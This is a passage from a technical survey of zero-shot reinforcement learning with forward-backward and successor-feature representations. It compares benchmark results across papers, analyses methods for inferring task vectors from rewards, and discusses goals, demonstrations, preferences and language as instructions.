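OGBench tests how well agents reach goals. A four-legged "ant" crosses mazes, and a robot arm moves a cube or rearranges a scene containing a drawer, a window and a cube. The data usually come from a noisy expert instead of an explorer. Rewards are sparse, and the score is the percentage of episodes in which the agent succeeds. In some versions, the agent receives small colour images instead of exact coordinates.

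Researchers usually specify a task by giving the agent a sample of recorded states with their rewards. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 such states per task, and Zheng and colleagues used 100,000.

A raw score is hard to interpret. If an agent scores 247 out of 1,000 for running, the method may be weak, or the buffer may contain too little fast running for any method to learn from. Touati and colleagues therefore also trained agents with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, on the same buffers with the task's rewards attached. They reported each zero-shot score as a percentage of the TD3 score, since a poor buffer would lower both scores.

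### The 2022 comparison

Touati and colleagues ran the first broad comparison in 2022. They tested FB and ten versions of successor features, each with a different way of learning the basic features. The tests covered 13 tasks in four environments: four each for Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, and one in a four-room maze, where a point had to reach 20 goals. They trained each method on all three buffers, except for one that could train only on its own buffer, and repeated every combination with ten random seeds. All methods shared the same settings, which the researchers had tuned by hand on Walker with the RND buffer. The maze had separate settings.

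On average, FB reached 81% of the supervised score, and 85% on the RND buffer. Laplacian features came second with 74%. No other method was reliable across tasks and buffers.

The clearest failures were in the maze. With the RND buffer, FB and Laplacian features both scored about 710. Features that a network learned by reconstructing the state, predicting the next state or inferring the action between two states all scored below 10. Touati and colleagues found that only 15% to 33% of these features' 100 dimensions still varied measurably between states. The network could meet its training objective using only the point's position and velocity, so the objective did not require it to learn more.

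On the other bodies, FB often lost to simpler methods. For Quadruped on the RND buffer, features from an untrained network with random weights averaged 685, against 606 for FB. On Cheetah, features trained to infer actions beat FB on the APS and Proto buffers (688 to 583 and 653 to 504) but scored lower on RND (350 to 513). So the case for FB in 2022 was that it never failed badly, which arguably matters most for an agent whose tasks are unknown.

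The percentages can also be misleading. Touati and colleagues point out that TD3 itself did poorly on Quadruped with the Proto buffer, so dividing by its low scores made next-state features look much stronger than their returns justified.

### Retests in 2026

Zheng and colleagues compared FB with one-step FB, their variant that predicts future visits only for the behaviour policy. They also tested several ways of learning basic features, including ICVF, which learns them by predicting the states an agent will pass through on its way to a goal. The table gives average returns for the first four rows (out of 250 for Jaco) and percentage success rates for the rest.

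| Domain | Laplacian | ICVF | Hilbert | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 228 | 619 | 393 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 125 | 187 | 116 | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 462 | 546 | 352 | 246 | 645 |
| Jaco | 3 | 23 | 20 | 10 | 22 |
| Large ant maze | 9 | 23 | 34 | 25 | 30 |
| Ant maze with teleporters | 3 | 29 | 19 | 16 | 11 |
| One cube | 6 | 13 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Scene | 4 | 8 | 19 | 6 | 8 |
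| One cube, from images | – | – | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Scene, from images | – | – | 4 | 13 | 16 |

One-step FB did much better than FB on Cheetah and Quadruped. On Walker it did slightly worse, by less than the variation between seeds, and ICVF did far better than both. With exact coordinates, one-step FB almost never managed to move the cube, while Hilbert representations succeeded in 30% of episodes. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a sparse goal reward reduces the task vector in FB methods to the backward representation of a single state, whereas Hilbert representations and ICVF explicitly learn distances to goals. Surprisingly, both FB methods did better with images than with coordinates, while Hilbert representations did much worse. This may be partly because the image versions used different training settings.

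Zheng and colleagues claim that one-step FB is 1.4 times better than FB. They divide one-step FB's score by FB's in each of the ten domains, and the ratios average 1.43. High ratios in Quadruped (2.6) and Jaco (2.2) raise this average, and the median is only 1.28. On the cube, a rise from 2% to 3% counts as a ratio of 1.5, although both agents nearly always fail.

The other figure is an average improvement of 24% in zero-shot performance, but they don't specify the comparison. The figure matches one-step FB's average lead over the best other method in the four domains where one-step FB came first (Cheetah, Quadruped and the two with images). If they calculated it that way, it leaves out the domains where one-step FB lost. Over all ten domains, however, one-step FB scored on average 17% below the best other method in each. That is a demanding standard, since no single method was best everywhere.

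Bagatella and colleagues compared eight methods in the paper that introduced TD-JEPA, which trains basic features and successor features together. In their results, as listed by Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), TD-JEPA averaged 661 across Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped and a point-mass environment, FB averaged 648, and Laplacian features came last with 591. FB was the best of the eight on Walker and the point mass and the worst on Quadruped.

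Yao and colleagues added their own method, ABI, which doesn't train a policy for each task vector. A policy that only imitates the data proposes short sequences of actions, and ABI scores them using successor features of the behaviour policy. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the process. The imitation policy averaged 58 on the four bodies by itself and 655 with ABI's best form of guidance, close to TD-JEPA and FB. On OGBench, the success rate rose from 3% to 39%. This supports Zheng and colleagues' view that predictions for the behaviour policy can be enough for these tasks. However, comparing proposals at every step takes more computation than running a single policy, so ABI fits the definition of zero-shot less clearly.

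Jajoo and colleagues compared their latent-dynamics method, which learns features by predicting those of the next few states, with FB and Proto Successor Measure. All three used the RND buffer and 512 dimensions. They nearly tied on average over Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped and the point mass, with 586 for the latent-dynamics method, 576 for FB and 580 for Proto Successor Measure. FB led on Walker only because it scored 977 on flipping, where neither of the others exceeded 622. FB had scored 578 on that task in 2022 with the same buffer, so the 977 looks anomalous.

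### Why the rankings disagree

The scores of FB itself differ more between papers than the scores of competing methods do within most of them. These are its average returns on ExORL data:

| Tests by | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touati and colleagues, RND buffer | 654 | 513 | 606 |
| Jajoo and colleagues | 764 | 377 | 554 |
| Bagatella and colleagues | 812 | 673 | 596 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 400 | 271 | 246 |

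At least three of the four groups used the RND buffer, though Bagatella and colleagues may have averaged over a slightly different set of tasks. FB did much worse in Zheng and colleagues' tests than in the other groups' tests, which makes one-step FB's improvement over it look larger. One-step FB scored 645 on Quadruped, which is 2.6 times FB's score in the same tests but only 6% above FB's 2022 score. On Walker and Cheetah, it scored well below FB's 2022 results.

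One-step FB also scored lower when another group ran it. Yao and colleagues used the released code and got 129 on Walker, 364 on Cheetah and 314 on Quadruped, whereas Zheng and colleagues had reported 379, 378 and 645. Even random features averaged 685 on Quadruped in 2022 but 171 in Jajoo and colleagues' tests. Since random features involve no representation learning, most of that difference has to come from how each group trained the successor features and policies.

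Zheng and colleagues rewrote all the methods in one codebase, which in principle makes the comparison fairer but can weaken methods that depended on details of their original code. One such detail is how strongly the policy has to imitate the data. Imitation helps if an expert produced the data, but it can hurt if an exploring agent did. Removing the term that enforces imitation improved one-step FB's performance by a factor of 1.6 on ExORL but worsened it on OGBench.

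Zheng and colleagues searched for the best weight on this term for each method and domain. For FB, the search included zero, which worked best on every ExORL body. For Laplacian features, the smallest weight they tried was 0.3, and they chose 30 for Walker. Laplacian features then averaged 228 on Walker, compared with 613 on the same buffer in 2022. The low score probably reflects the policy training more than the features, though a weight of zero might not have closed the gap, since 30 worked better than 0.3.

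Which method does best also depends on the data and the reward. On Cheetah, the action-inferring features went from beating FB to losing to it when only the buffer changed. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the expert data in two ant mazes with highly suboptimal trajectories, both FB and one-step FB did worse. Methods that learn distances between states do well on OGBench's sparse goals, but they have less of an advantage when the reward is for running at a certain speed. Researchers also describe the rewards inconsistently. For example, Jajoo and colleagues call Cheetah's rewards sparse, although they rise steadily with speed.

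Other settings also differ, such as the number of dimensions (50 or 512 for the same bodies), the length of training and how the agent samples its practice tasks. Bendib and colleagues got an average gain of 20% by changing only the practice tasks, which is larger than the 12% gap between the best and worst of the eight methods in the TD-JEPA paper. Jajoo and colleagues note that FB and Proto Successor Measure are sensitive to tuning. Researchers know their own method best, and FB, TD-JEPA and the latent-dynamics method each have the highest average in their own developers' tests, but the latent-dynamics method came seventh of eight in the TD-JEPA tests.

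Small differences between methods therefore mean little, even when they come from the same paper. Findings are more dependable when several groups report them or when they are too large for tuning to explain, such as the failure of state-reconstructing features in the 2022 maze. FB is a strong general method on dense locomotion tasks in three of the four sets of tests. Nobody has convincingly shown that any of its successors is better on all kinds of task.

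### What the tests leave out

All the environments in the 2022 comparison were deterministic, and Touati and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold in other environments. OGBench includes a maze with teleporters, where the same move can lead to different places. Between the large deterministic maze and this one, the share of successful episodes fell from 30% to 11% for one-step FB and from 25% to 16% for FB, but rose from 23% to 29% for ICVF. The two mazes also differ in layout, so randomness may not be the only cause, but the results give some reason to doubt that rankings from deterministic environments also hold in random ones.

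The test scenes are small. Zheng and colleagues' manipulation tasks involve a single cube, sometimes with a drawer and a window, and even there the best method succeeds in less than a third of episodes. An agent in a cluttered kitchen would have to represent rewards that depend on the positions of dozens of objects. Touati and colleagues think that large problems will require some prior knowledge about the tasks.

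The tasks also cover little of what a user might ask for, although the methods are meant to handle any reward function. Each body has only four tasks, nearly all about speed, posture or reaching a place. Touati and colleagues argue for zero-shot agents with examples such as a command to fetch an object while avoiding a certain area, but none of their 13 tasks combines a goal with a prohibition. An agent could score well on all of them and still enter an area it was told to avoid.

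The main tables in the 2026 papers by Zheng and colleagues and by Jajoo and colleagues give raw returns but no results for a supervised agent trained on the same data. They show which zero-shot method did better under one group's settings, but not how much performance an agent loses by learning without the reward. For that, the best broad estimate is still the 81% from 2022.

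## Turning a reward function into a task vector

All of these test scores depend on how the agent compresses the reward function into a task vector. A wrong vector makes the agent run the wrong policy, however good its stored policies are. Several papers since 2025 suggest that the compression often produces a wrong vector.

### Regression and averaging

The agent starts with a sample of labelled states, each with its reward. With successor features, it looks for the vector z that brings φ(s)·z as close as possible to r(s), measured by the average squared error. This is ordinary least squares, and it has an exact solution:

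z = ( E[ φ(s) φ(s)ᵀ ] )⁻¹ E[ r(s) φ(s) ]

An FB agent usually skips the inverse matrix and computes z = E[ r(s) B(s) ], because its training pushes the average of BBᵀ towards the identity.

Skipping the inverse is safe only if the labelled states have the same distribution as the training data. Suppose B has one component for the west of an environment and one for the east, each equal to √2 in its own half and 0 in the other, and the training data cover both halves equally. For a reward of 1 everywhere, the average is z = (0.71, 0.71), which represents a reward of 1 in each half. If 90% of the labelled states come from the west, the average becomes (1.27, 0.14), which represents a reward of 1.8 in the west and 0.2 in the east. Least squares returns (0.71, 0.71) from either sample. As Ollivier notes, the inverse makes z independent of the sampling distribution if the reward is in the span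 of the features.

For a reward in the span, 50 sufficiently different states would determine 50 weights. Most rewards are not in the span, so researchers use far more. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 labelled states for most of its tests and 50,000 for a simulated humanoid. A simulator can label states with almost no effort, but Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* that other users may not have the training data, or may have to judge success from images. At five seconds per image, 10,000 labels would take a person about 14 hours.

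Adding features doesn't reliably improve the result. Tu and colleagues trained Hilbert representations of different sizes for a medium-sized ant maze, with the same number of labelled states for each. When they chose z by least squares, the agent succeeded in 74% of episodes with 50 features, 25% with 200 and 9% with 500. With a different method of choosing z, the same networks succeeded in 80% to 88% of episodes at every size. So the larger networks contained good policies, but least squares didn't select them.

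### A goal and a hazard

No choice of z can help when the features have lost a distinction that the task depends on. Suppose an environment has four equally common states, two in the west and two in the east. One eastern state is a goal and the other is a hazard, but the basic features only indicate whether a state is in the west or the east.

| | West, state 1 | West, state 2 | East, goal | East, hazard |
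|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Best fit | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward minus fit | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

The best fit in the east is 0.25, the average of 1 and −0.5. The agent therefore goes east, but it rates the hazard as highly as the goal. More labels would not change this, because every z gives the two states the same fitted reward.

The fit also depends on how often each state occurs in the sample. If the hazard appears three times as often as the goal, the fitted reward in the east falls to −0.125 and the agent stays in the west instead of going east, even though the user's reward function is the same. Including the inverse matrix doesn't prevent this, because the reward is outside the span.

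The agent can detect the problem before it acts by computing the residual, which is the difference between the labels and the fitted rewards. Here the residual has a size of 0.75 at both eastern states, three times the fitted reward. A system could report this to the user as a warning that the agent may not have represented the task properly.

Such a warning would not be fully reliable. On the ring of eight states, the fitted reward at the goal was also 0.75 too low, yet the agent behaved optimally because the fit was still highest there. An agent can also miss a hazard that is absent from its labelled sample. If a hazard accounts for one in 100,000 recorded states, a random sample of 10,000 will contain no example of it about nine times out of ten.

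### Why rare states count for little

Even when a suitable z exists, least squares may not find it. It sums squared errors over the sample, so a state that occurs a thousand times has a thousand times the influence of one that occurs once. But an agent's return depends on the states it will visit, and a good policy may spend most of its time in states that are rare in the data.

For example, suppose that 99 of every 100 recorded states are ordinary ground with a reward of 0.1, and the other is a goal with a reward of 1. The agent has a single feature, equal to 1 on ordinary ground and −1 at the goal, so any negative z would send it to the goal. Setting z = −1 fits the goal exactly but is off by 1.1 on each ordinary state, for a total squared error of about 120. Least squares gives z = 0.089, with a total squared error of 1.2. The agent then avoids the goal and receives a tenth of the reward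 it could. Subtracting the average reward from every recorded reward would correct this example, but it doesn't remove the general bias towards common states.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the bias with an FB agent in a ring-shaped area. The training data were dense near the inner edge and sparse further out. The rewards were shaped like a square, two circles and a cross. The standard average produced blurred versions of these rewards that mostly reflected the dense region. Other task vectors reproduced the shapes much more sharply with the same B, so the features did not cause the blurring.

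A simple remedy is to give states with high rewards more weight. For the humanoid, Asadulaev and colleagues used an existing formula that multiplies each term of the average by exp(10 r(s)). A state with a reward of 1 then has about 150 times the weight of a state with a reward of 0.5.

### Beyond least squares

Tu and colleagues developed a more elaborate remedy called BLS, for "beyond least squares". They begin with a bound on the value that an agent loses by following the best policy for the fitted reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

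lost value ≤ (difference in visits) × (largest error in the fitted reward)

The difference in visits is the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences between the two policies' successor measures, for the starting state that makes this sum largest.

The bound holds because the lost value equals the difference in visits multiplied by the true reward, and the true reward is the fitted reward plus the fitting error. The agent's policy is the best one for the fitted reward, so the fitted reward cannot add to the loss. The rest is the difference in visits multiplied by the fitting error, which is at most the product in the bound.

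Each policy's visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the difference is at most 2/(1 − γ). Substituting this maximum gives the earlier bound for rewards outside the span, 2δ/(1 − γ). The loss can reach this bound in the goal-and-hazard example. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can move to any state and stay there, staying at the goal is worth 10 and staying at the hazard is worth −5. An agent that chooses the hazard therefore loses 15, which equals the bound of 20 × 0.75. If the agent happens to choose the goal instead, the difference in visits and the loss are both zero, although the fit is just as poor.

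Least squares reduces the fitting error but does not account for the difference in visits. An agent can't calculate that difference, because it would already need to know the best policy. Tu and colleagues therefore rely on two rules of thumb: good policies spend more time in high-reward states, and rewards that rank states similarly lead to similar behaviour. They acknowledge that the second rule is an empirical observation. It can fail, because raising a distant reward from 2 to 200 may justify a long journey without changing the ranking.

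BLS divides the labelled states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N. When rewards are sparse, G contains the states with the maximum reward, and when they are dense it contains the top 5%. Starting from the least-squares solution z₀, the algorithm adjusts z to reduce

log Σ exp( −φ(s)·z ) over G + log Σ exp( φ(s)·z ) over N + λ E[ ( φ(s)·z − φ(s)·z₀ )² ]

The two logarithms form a contrastive loss, which raises the fitted rewards in G and lowers those in N. The largest terms dominate a sum of exponentials, so the loss concentrates on the states in G with the lowest fitted rewards and the states in N with the highest. Repeated states affect the fit much less than in least squares, because a thousand copies of a state in N add only about 7 to the logarithm. The remaining term is a trust region, which keeps the fitted rewards close to the least-squares fit. A small λ worked best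 for sparse rewards and a large one for dense rewards. The algorithm runs 500 gradient steps in less than a second for most tasks and in 1.4 seconds for the humanoid.

BLS can't solve the goal-and-hazard example, because the goal and the hazard have identical features. Even with better features, its contrastive loss would not separate a hazard from empty ground, since both belong to N, leaving only the trust region to preserve that difference.

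### How much BLS helps

These are success rates on OGBench with exact coordinates:

| Representation and test | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|
| FB, medium ant maze | 77.5% | 88.8% |
| FB, large ant maze with short trajectories to join | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| FB, average of nine domains | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| Hilbert, average of nine domains | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| TD-JEPA, average of nine domains | 32.6% | 45.3% |

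The fall on the large maze shows that the rules of thumb don't always hold, although with only three random seeds some of it may be noise. On average, FB leads TD-JEPA by eight percentage points with least squares, but the two are about equal with BLS. Some of the differences that researchers attribute to training may therefore come from how well least squares suits each set of features. Tu and colleagues also trained a goal-conditioned agent with Hilbert representations, and it averaged 37.7%, slightly below the zero-shot agent's 39.1% with BLS.

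The gains are smaller and less consistent when rewards are dense. In the DeepMind Control Suite, BLS raised scores on 18 of 20 tasks when Tu and colleagues averaged the results of four representations. With FB alone, scores rose on ten tasks and fell on the other ten, and two point-mass tasks accounted for about four-fifths of the total gain.

On the humanoid, which used a variant of FB, BLS scored higher than least squares on 42 of 45 tasks. Across five separately trained versions of the agent, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.65 of an expert's. The exponentially weighted average reached 0.61 without any optimisation, so a simple change of weights achieves most of this gain. BLS did best when it started from the weighted average, scoring 0.70.

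### Correcting for where a policy goes

Asadulaev and colleagues proposed zero-shot off-policy learning (ZOL), which searches for a z whose policy should collect a high reward according to the agent's own predictions. It uses the visit ratios that F·B already estimates, averaged over starting states and scaled to average about 1:

w_z(s) = (1 − γ) μ(z)·B(s)

where μ(z) is the average of F(s₀, π_z(s₀), z) over a few hundred stored starting states. The average of w_z(s) r(s) over the labelled data then estimates the policy's return, scaled by 1 − γ. ZOL adjusts z for 100 to 200 gradient steps to increase this estimate, without interacting with the environment. It also subtracts the average reward, forces the ratios to be positive and penalises extreme ratios and large departures from the original z.

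In its basic form, the estimate adds no information about the reward beyond what is in z_r, the ordinary FB average of r(s)B(s). Substituting the formula for w_z gives (1 − γ) μ(z)·z_r, so ZOL compares the stored policies by their predicted values for the task vector z_r. This can correct for a badly trained policy at z_r, but only the adjustments to the ratios can recover details of the reward that z_r has lost.

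In its developers' tests, ZOL raised FB's average return on 16 control tasks from 592.5 to 627.2, and its average success on OGBench from 45% to 47%. The developers chose the settings separately for each control task. When they varied the settings systematically, each value gave an average return of only about 594 to 596, hardly better than FB alone. Tu and colleagues also tested ZOL on OGBench and found no average gain (40.2%, against 40.8% for least squares). Success rose from 8% to 34% on the manipulation scene but fell by 11 to 18 percentage points in three of the five mazes.

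### Learning more by acting

An agent can also gather new evidence from the environment. The two algorithms in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, ReLA and LoLA, use this evidence to improve on the least-squares z.

ReLA (residual latent adaptation) adds back the residual, the part of the reward that the regression missed. A policy's true Q-function is the sum of its Q-functions for the fitted reward and for the residual. The pretrained agent already estimates the first, so ReLA trains a small network on new transitions to estimate the second. It then adjusts z to increase the sum. In the goal-and-hazard example, this network could learn that the goal is better than the hazard, but that would help only if one of the stored policies goes to the goal and avoids the hazard.

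LoLA (lookahead latent adaptation) draws several task vectors near the current one, z, and runs their policies from the same state for 100 or 250 steps. It adds up the true rewards, uses the pretrained value estimate for the rewards after that, and moves z towards the vectors that did best. This requires repeatedly returning the environment to a chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a physical robot.

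The two algorithms improved on zero-shot performance by 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes. LoLA improved steadily, while ReLA often got worse before improving. In a separate experiment, a search over z that used the true reward for three million steps also found much better policies than least squares had selected, so the pretrained agents evidently already contained these policies.

Both algorithms did much worse on OGBench, where Tu and colleagues allowed them 20 episodes per task. Averaged over five representations, LoLA succeeded in 27.7% of episodes and ReLA in 20.8%, compared with 28.7% for least squares without adaptation and 35.1% for BLS. The rewards there are sparse, so an agent that rarely reaches its goal has little to learn from.

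ReLA and LoLA need an initial z, which normally comes from labelled states. OpTI-BFM, the method of Rupf and colleagues, removes this requirement. Like Bagot and colleagues' grid agent, it learns the task vector from the rewards it receives as it acts, but it controls simulated robots. After each step, the agent updates its least-squares estimate ẑ and a matrix V = λI + Σ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ, which records the features it has seen. It then chooses the z that maximises

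ψ(s, z)·ẑ + β √( ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z) )

where ψ(s, z) holds the successor features of π_z from the current state. The term ψ·ẑ is the policy's estimated value. The square root measures the uncertainty in that estimate, and it is large for policies that lead to features the agent has rarely seen. The agent therefore tries policies that might be good until it has evidence that they are not.

Rupf and colleagues prove that the expected total loss over n episodes grows no faster than d√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. In their experiments, a handful of episodes was enough to match or exceed standard inference with far more labelled data. The proof assumes perfect successor features and a reward that is in the span apart from random noise. A lost distinction violates the second assumption, because the error at the hazard is −0.75 every time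 rather than random. An agent that keeps landing there would conclude that the whole east is worth −0.5, and might leave without finding the goal.

### Which repairs are still zero-shot

| Method | What it uses at test time | Strictly zero-shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares or averaging | Labelled states | Yes |
| BLS | Labelled states, about a second of optimisation | Yes, if fitting z counts as elementary computation |
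| ZOL | Labelled states, stored starting states, a search using predicted visits | Borderline |
| ReLA | An initial z, new episodes, training of a small network | No |
| LoLA | An initial z, new episodes, resets to chosen states | No |
| OpTI-BFM | New episodes with rewards | No |

BLS meets the standard of instant extraction because it never evaluates a policy. Its 500 gradient steps are technically learning, as is any regression, but they adjust only the task vector. ZOL is harder to classify because it repeatedly evaluates candidate policies, much as generalised policy improvement does. OpTI-BFM trains no networks and its updates take very little compute, but the agent has to act before it has identified its task.

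## Goals, demonstrations and language as instructions

Few people could write a reward function for a cartwheel, but many could show one, pick the better of two attempts or ask for one in words. A pretrained zero-shot agent can follow such instructions without new training if they can be quickly converted into a vector z, because its policies depend on the task only through z.

### Goals

A user sends an FB agent to a goal state g by setting z = B(g), the task vector for a reward at g alone. The agent earns this reward at every step it spends at g, so it should go there and stay if it can.

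The goal has to be a complete state, which for Quadruped means all 78 numbers. Someone who only cares where the robot ends up would have to make up the other numbers, and the agent would treat them as part of the goal. One solution is to average B over many recorded states in the right place, which amounts to rewarding all of them. Another is to train B on position alone, as Touati and Ollivier did in Ms. Pacman.

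A goal also doesn't specify the route. Because z is a linear function of the reward, a user can penalise a hazard h on the way by subtracting a multiple of B(h) from z. This works only if B distinguishes h from its surroundings.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states from an expert. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, convert it into a task vector by way of a reward function. Let ρₑ(s) be the share of the demonstration that the expert spends in state s, and ρ(s) the share of that state in the training data. The reward is the ratio ρₑ(s)/ρ(s). A state that takes up 40% of the demonstration but only 2% of the data has a reward of 20, and a state that the expert never visits has a reward of 0. The standard formula for z then gives

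z = Σ ρ(s) · ( ρₑ(s)/ρ(s) ) · B(s) = Σ ρₑ(s) B(s)

The data distribution ρ cancels, so z is the average of B over the demonstrated states. The agent needs neither the expert's actions nor the training data.

The average ignores the order of the states. Suppose an expert walks clockwise at a steady pace round the ring of eight states, and the training data cover the ring evenly. The ratio is then 1 everywhere, so all policies are equally good and the agent learns nothing from the demonstration. The problem disappears if the state includes the direction of movement, because the expert then visits only clockwise states. Pirotta and colleagues used simulated robots whose states include velocities. For other environments, they suggest training B on pairs of consecutive states.

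Maximising this reward is also different from copying the expert. If the expert divides its time between two places, an agent that can stay in the one with the higher ratio will collect the most reward by never leaving.

Pirotta and colleagues therefore tried other ways of using the same FB agent. One searches for the z whose policy is most likely to take the expert's actions, which requires a recording of those actions. Another, feature matching, searches for a z such that F(s, z), the features the agent predicts it will meet from a demonstrated state s, agrees with the features the expert met after s. It compares the two separately for each s, because averaging over starting states can hide differences between policies. For example, a policy that keeps swapping between two states and one that always stays put both spend half their time in each state when averaged over the two starting states.

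A simpler option is to follow the expert's trajectory. At each step, the agent uses the B of the state that the expert reached ten steps later as its task vector. Humanoid controllers track motions similarly, by summing B over several upcoming states.

The tests covered 21 tasks for Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped and a maze, with one demonstration per task. The score is the agent's return as a percentage of the expert's.

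| Method | Score | Time per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| FB, average of B | 68.8% | Under 5 seconds |
| FB, search for z by the expert's actions | 68.2% | 1 minute |
| FB, search for z by feature matching | 50.9% | – |
| FB, chasing the expert | 76.6% | – |
| Ordinary behavioural cloning | 30.9% | 3 hours 14 minutes |
| TD3 with rewards for demonstrated states | 70.0% | 7 hours 3 minutes |

The average of B performed nearly as well as the best method that trains a new policy for each demonstration, and it was thousands of times faster once the agent had been pretrained. But the experts suited the method, because they were TD3 agents trained to maximise a reward, and every FB policy is also meant to be optimal for some reward. A human demonstrator may not be optimal for any simple reward.

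Following the expert also works when the behaviour changes over time. In another test, Walker had to copy sequences of yoga poses, holding each for 100 steps. The FB agent scored 49.5, about the same as an agent trained specifically to reach goals (50.8). But the method can follow only one recording, and it has nothing to follow once the recording ends. Its lead over the other FB methods also disappeared when the agent started from different states than the expert.

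### Preferences

Comparing two clips is often easier than giving a demonstration. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, find z from a set of such comparisons. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which people usually prefer the clip with the higher total reward but sometimes choose the other one. If the reward is B(s)·z, and b₁ and b₂ are the averages of B over two clips of equal length, the model becomes

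P(first clip preferred) = exp(z·b₁) / ( exp(z·b₁) + exp(z·b₂) )

The algorithm looks for the z that makes the recorded choices most likely. This is logistic regression with at most a few hundred unknowns, and the search can't get stuck in a false optimum. Yang and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of training a separate network to predict rewards from the preferences and then computing z as usual. The predicted rewards bunched together in the middle of the range, and the agent did much worse than with true rewards.

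Preferences can express a dislike that is hard to demonstrate. If a user prefers a clip with three balls to one with three balls and a hat, the weight for a feature that counts hats goes down. Averaging over demonstrated states could never make that weight negative.

The table shows average returns with 2,000 comparisons per task. The last column is for an FB agent that received 10,000 states with their true rewards.

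| Body | Search for z only | With fine-tuning | Best preference method without FB | FB with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 424 | 622 | 313 | 386 |
| Walker | 533 | 763 | 254 | 720 |
| Quadruped | 663 | 847 | 631 | 562 |
| Point mass | 69 | 571 | 338 | 399 |

(For Cheetah, the paper prints an average of 345 for the search alone, but its four task scores average 424.)

On the three robots, searching for z did better than methods that train a policy from preferences alone. It nearly always failed on the point mass, where the task is to reach a corner. Yang and colleagues blame this on data that rarely include some corners and on short clips that show little about the goal.

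Fine-tuning helped everywhere, but it changes F, B and the policy to suit one task, so the result is no longer a zero-shot agent. Yang and colleagues tested only the fine-tuned version on real human preferences, in tasks where a robot hand turns a pen or an arm presses a button. It did about as well as the best competing method on two of three datasets and clearly better on the third. In the other tests, a program generated the preferences by comparing true returns. There is therefore still little evidence that an agent can infer a z from human choices without fine-tuning.

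### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Suppose a user wants an agent to divide its time equally between two rooms. No reward function over states can specify exactly this goal. If one room has a higher reward, the agent should stay there, and if both have the same reward, every division of time is equally good. This is because a policy's value is the sum of its visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward, so it is linear in the visits. Spreading visits widely and matching a given distribution of states are non-linear objectives, which researchers call general utilities. Some safety constraints are also general utilities.

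An ordinary FB agent may not even have a suitable policy. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an environment with one state and two actions, in which the agent should use both actions equally often. FB policies always take the action with the highest value, so the agent may have one policy that always takes the first action and another that always takes the second, but none that mixes them evenly.

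Their method, soft FB, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The policies become

π_z(a | s) proportional to exp( F(s, a, z)·z + H(s, a, z) )

where H is the discounted entropy bonus that the agent expects to collect later. In the environment with two actions, rewards of 1 and 0 make the agent choose the better action 73% of the time, and rewards of 3 and 0 make it do so 95% of the time. The scale of the reward, which made no difference in ordinary FB, now controls how random the policy is. For a 70–30 split, the rewards have to differ by 0.85.

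Every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability is optimal for some reward with this bonus. Bagatella and colleagues use this to prove that an exact soft FB agent contains a nearly optimal policy for any differentiable function of the visits. They also rescale z to lie inside a ball of radius 1. The policy at the centre is completely random, and policies near the surface are almost deterministic.

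The theorem shows that a good z exists but gives no formula for finding it. At test time, the agent therefore draws 1,024 random task vectors, predicts the visits that each would produce, computes the objective from those visits and keeps the best vector. The predictions can come from F·B or from a separate generative model trained on the same data. The search needs no new experience, but the computation it requires grows with the number of candidates, so it does not meet the strict standard of instant extraction.

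In the simplest test, the agent's first action picks a point on a plane, and the agent stays there forever. It can only cover the plane by picking at random. With the generative model, soft FB scored 0.90 on this exploration task and ordinary FB scored 0.37. Both scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. Without the generative model, soft FB scored only 0.49 on exploration, so it depends heavily on good predictions of visits. On a task with a constraint, soft FB scored 0.65 and ordinary FB scored 0, but with only three random seeds the uncertainty was ±0.52.

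On simulated robots, Soft FB raised the joint entropy of visited states and actions by 5 to 9 units, depending on the environment, but raised the entropy of the visited states alone by only 0.4 to 1.9. Most of the increase therefore came from more random actions, which someone who asks a robot to explore widely probably doesn't care about. When the task was to imitate an expert, the match also improved much more for states and actions together than for states alone, and on Walker the match for states alone hardly improved.

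Some instructions, such as "go to A, then to B", depend on the order of events. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) trains agents on random instructions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for such statements. The system breaks each instruction into a sequence of simple conditions and gives the policy an updated sequence whenever the agent makes progress. An FB agent could do something similar by switching to a new z after each step, as it does when it follows an expert, but another program would have to keep track of the steps.

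### From a sentence to a policy

*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) turns a written instruction into a demonstration and then imitates it. Its three stages are called imagine, project and imitate.

In the first stage, a video model generates a short video of the agent's body doing what the sentence describes. Training this model requires no descriptions of the agent's behaviour, because an existing encoder, trained on internet videos and their text, maps videos and sentences into a shared space. The video model learns to reconstruct each recording of the agent from its position in that space. At test time, it generates a video from the position of a sentence instead.

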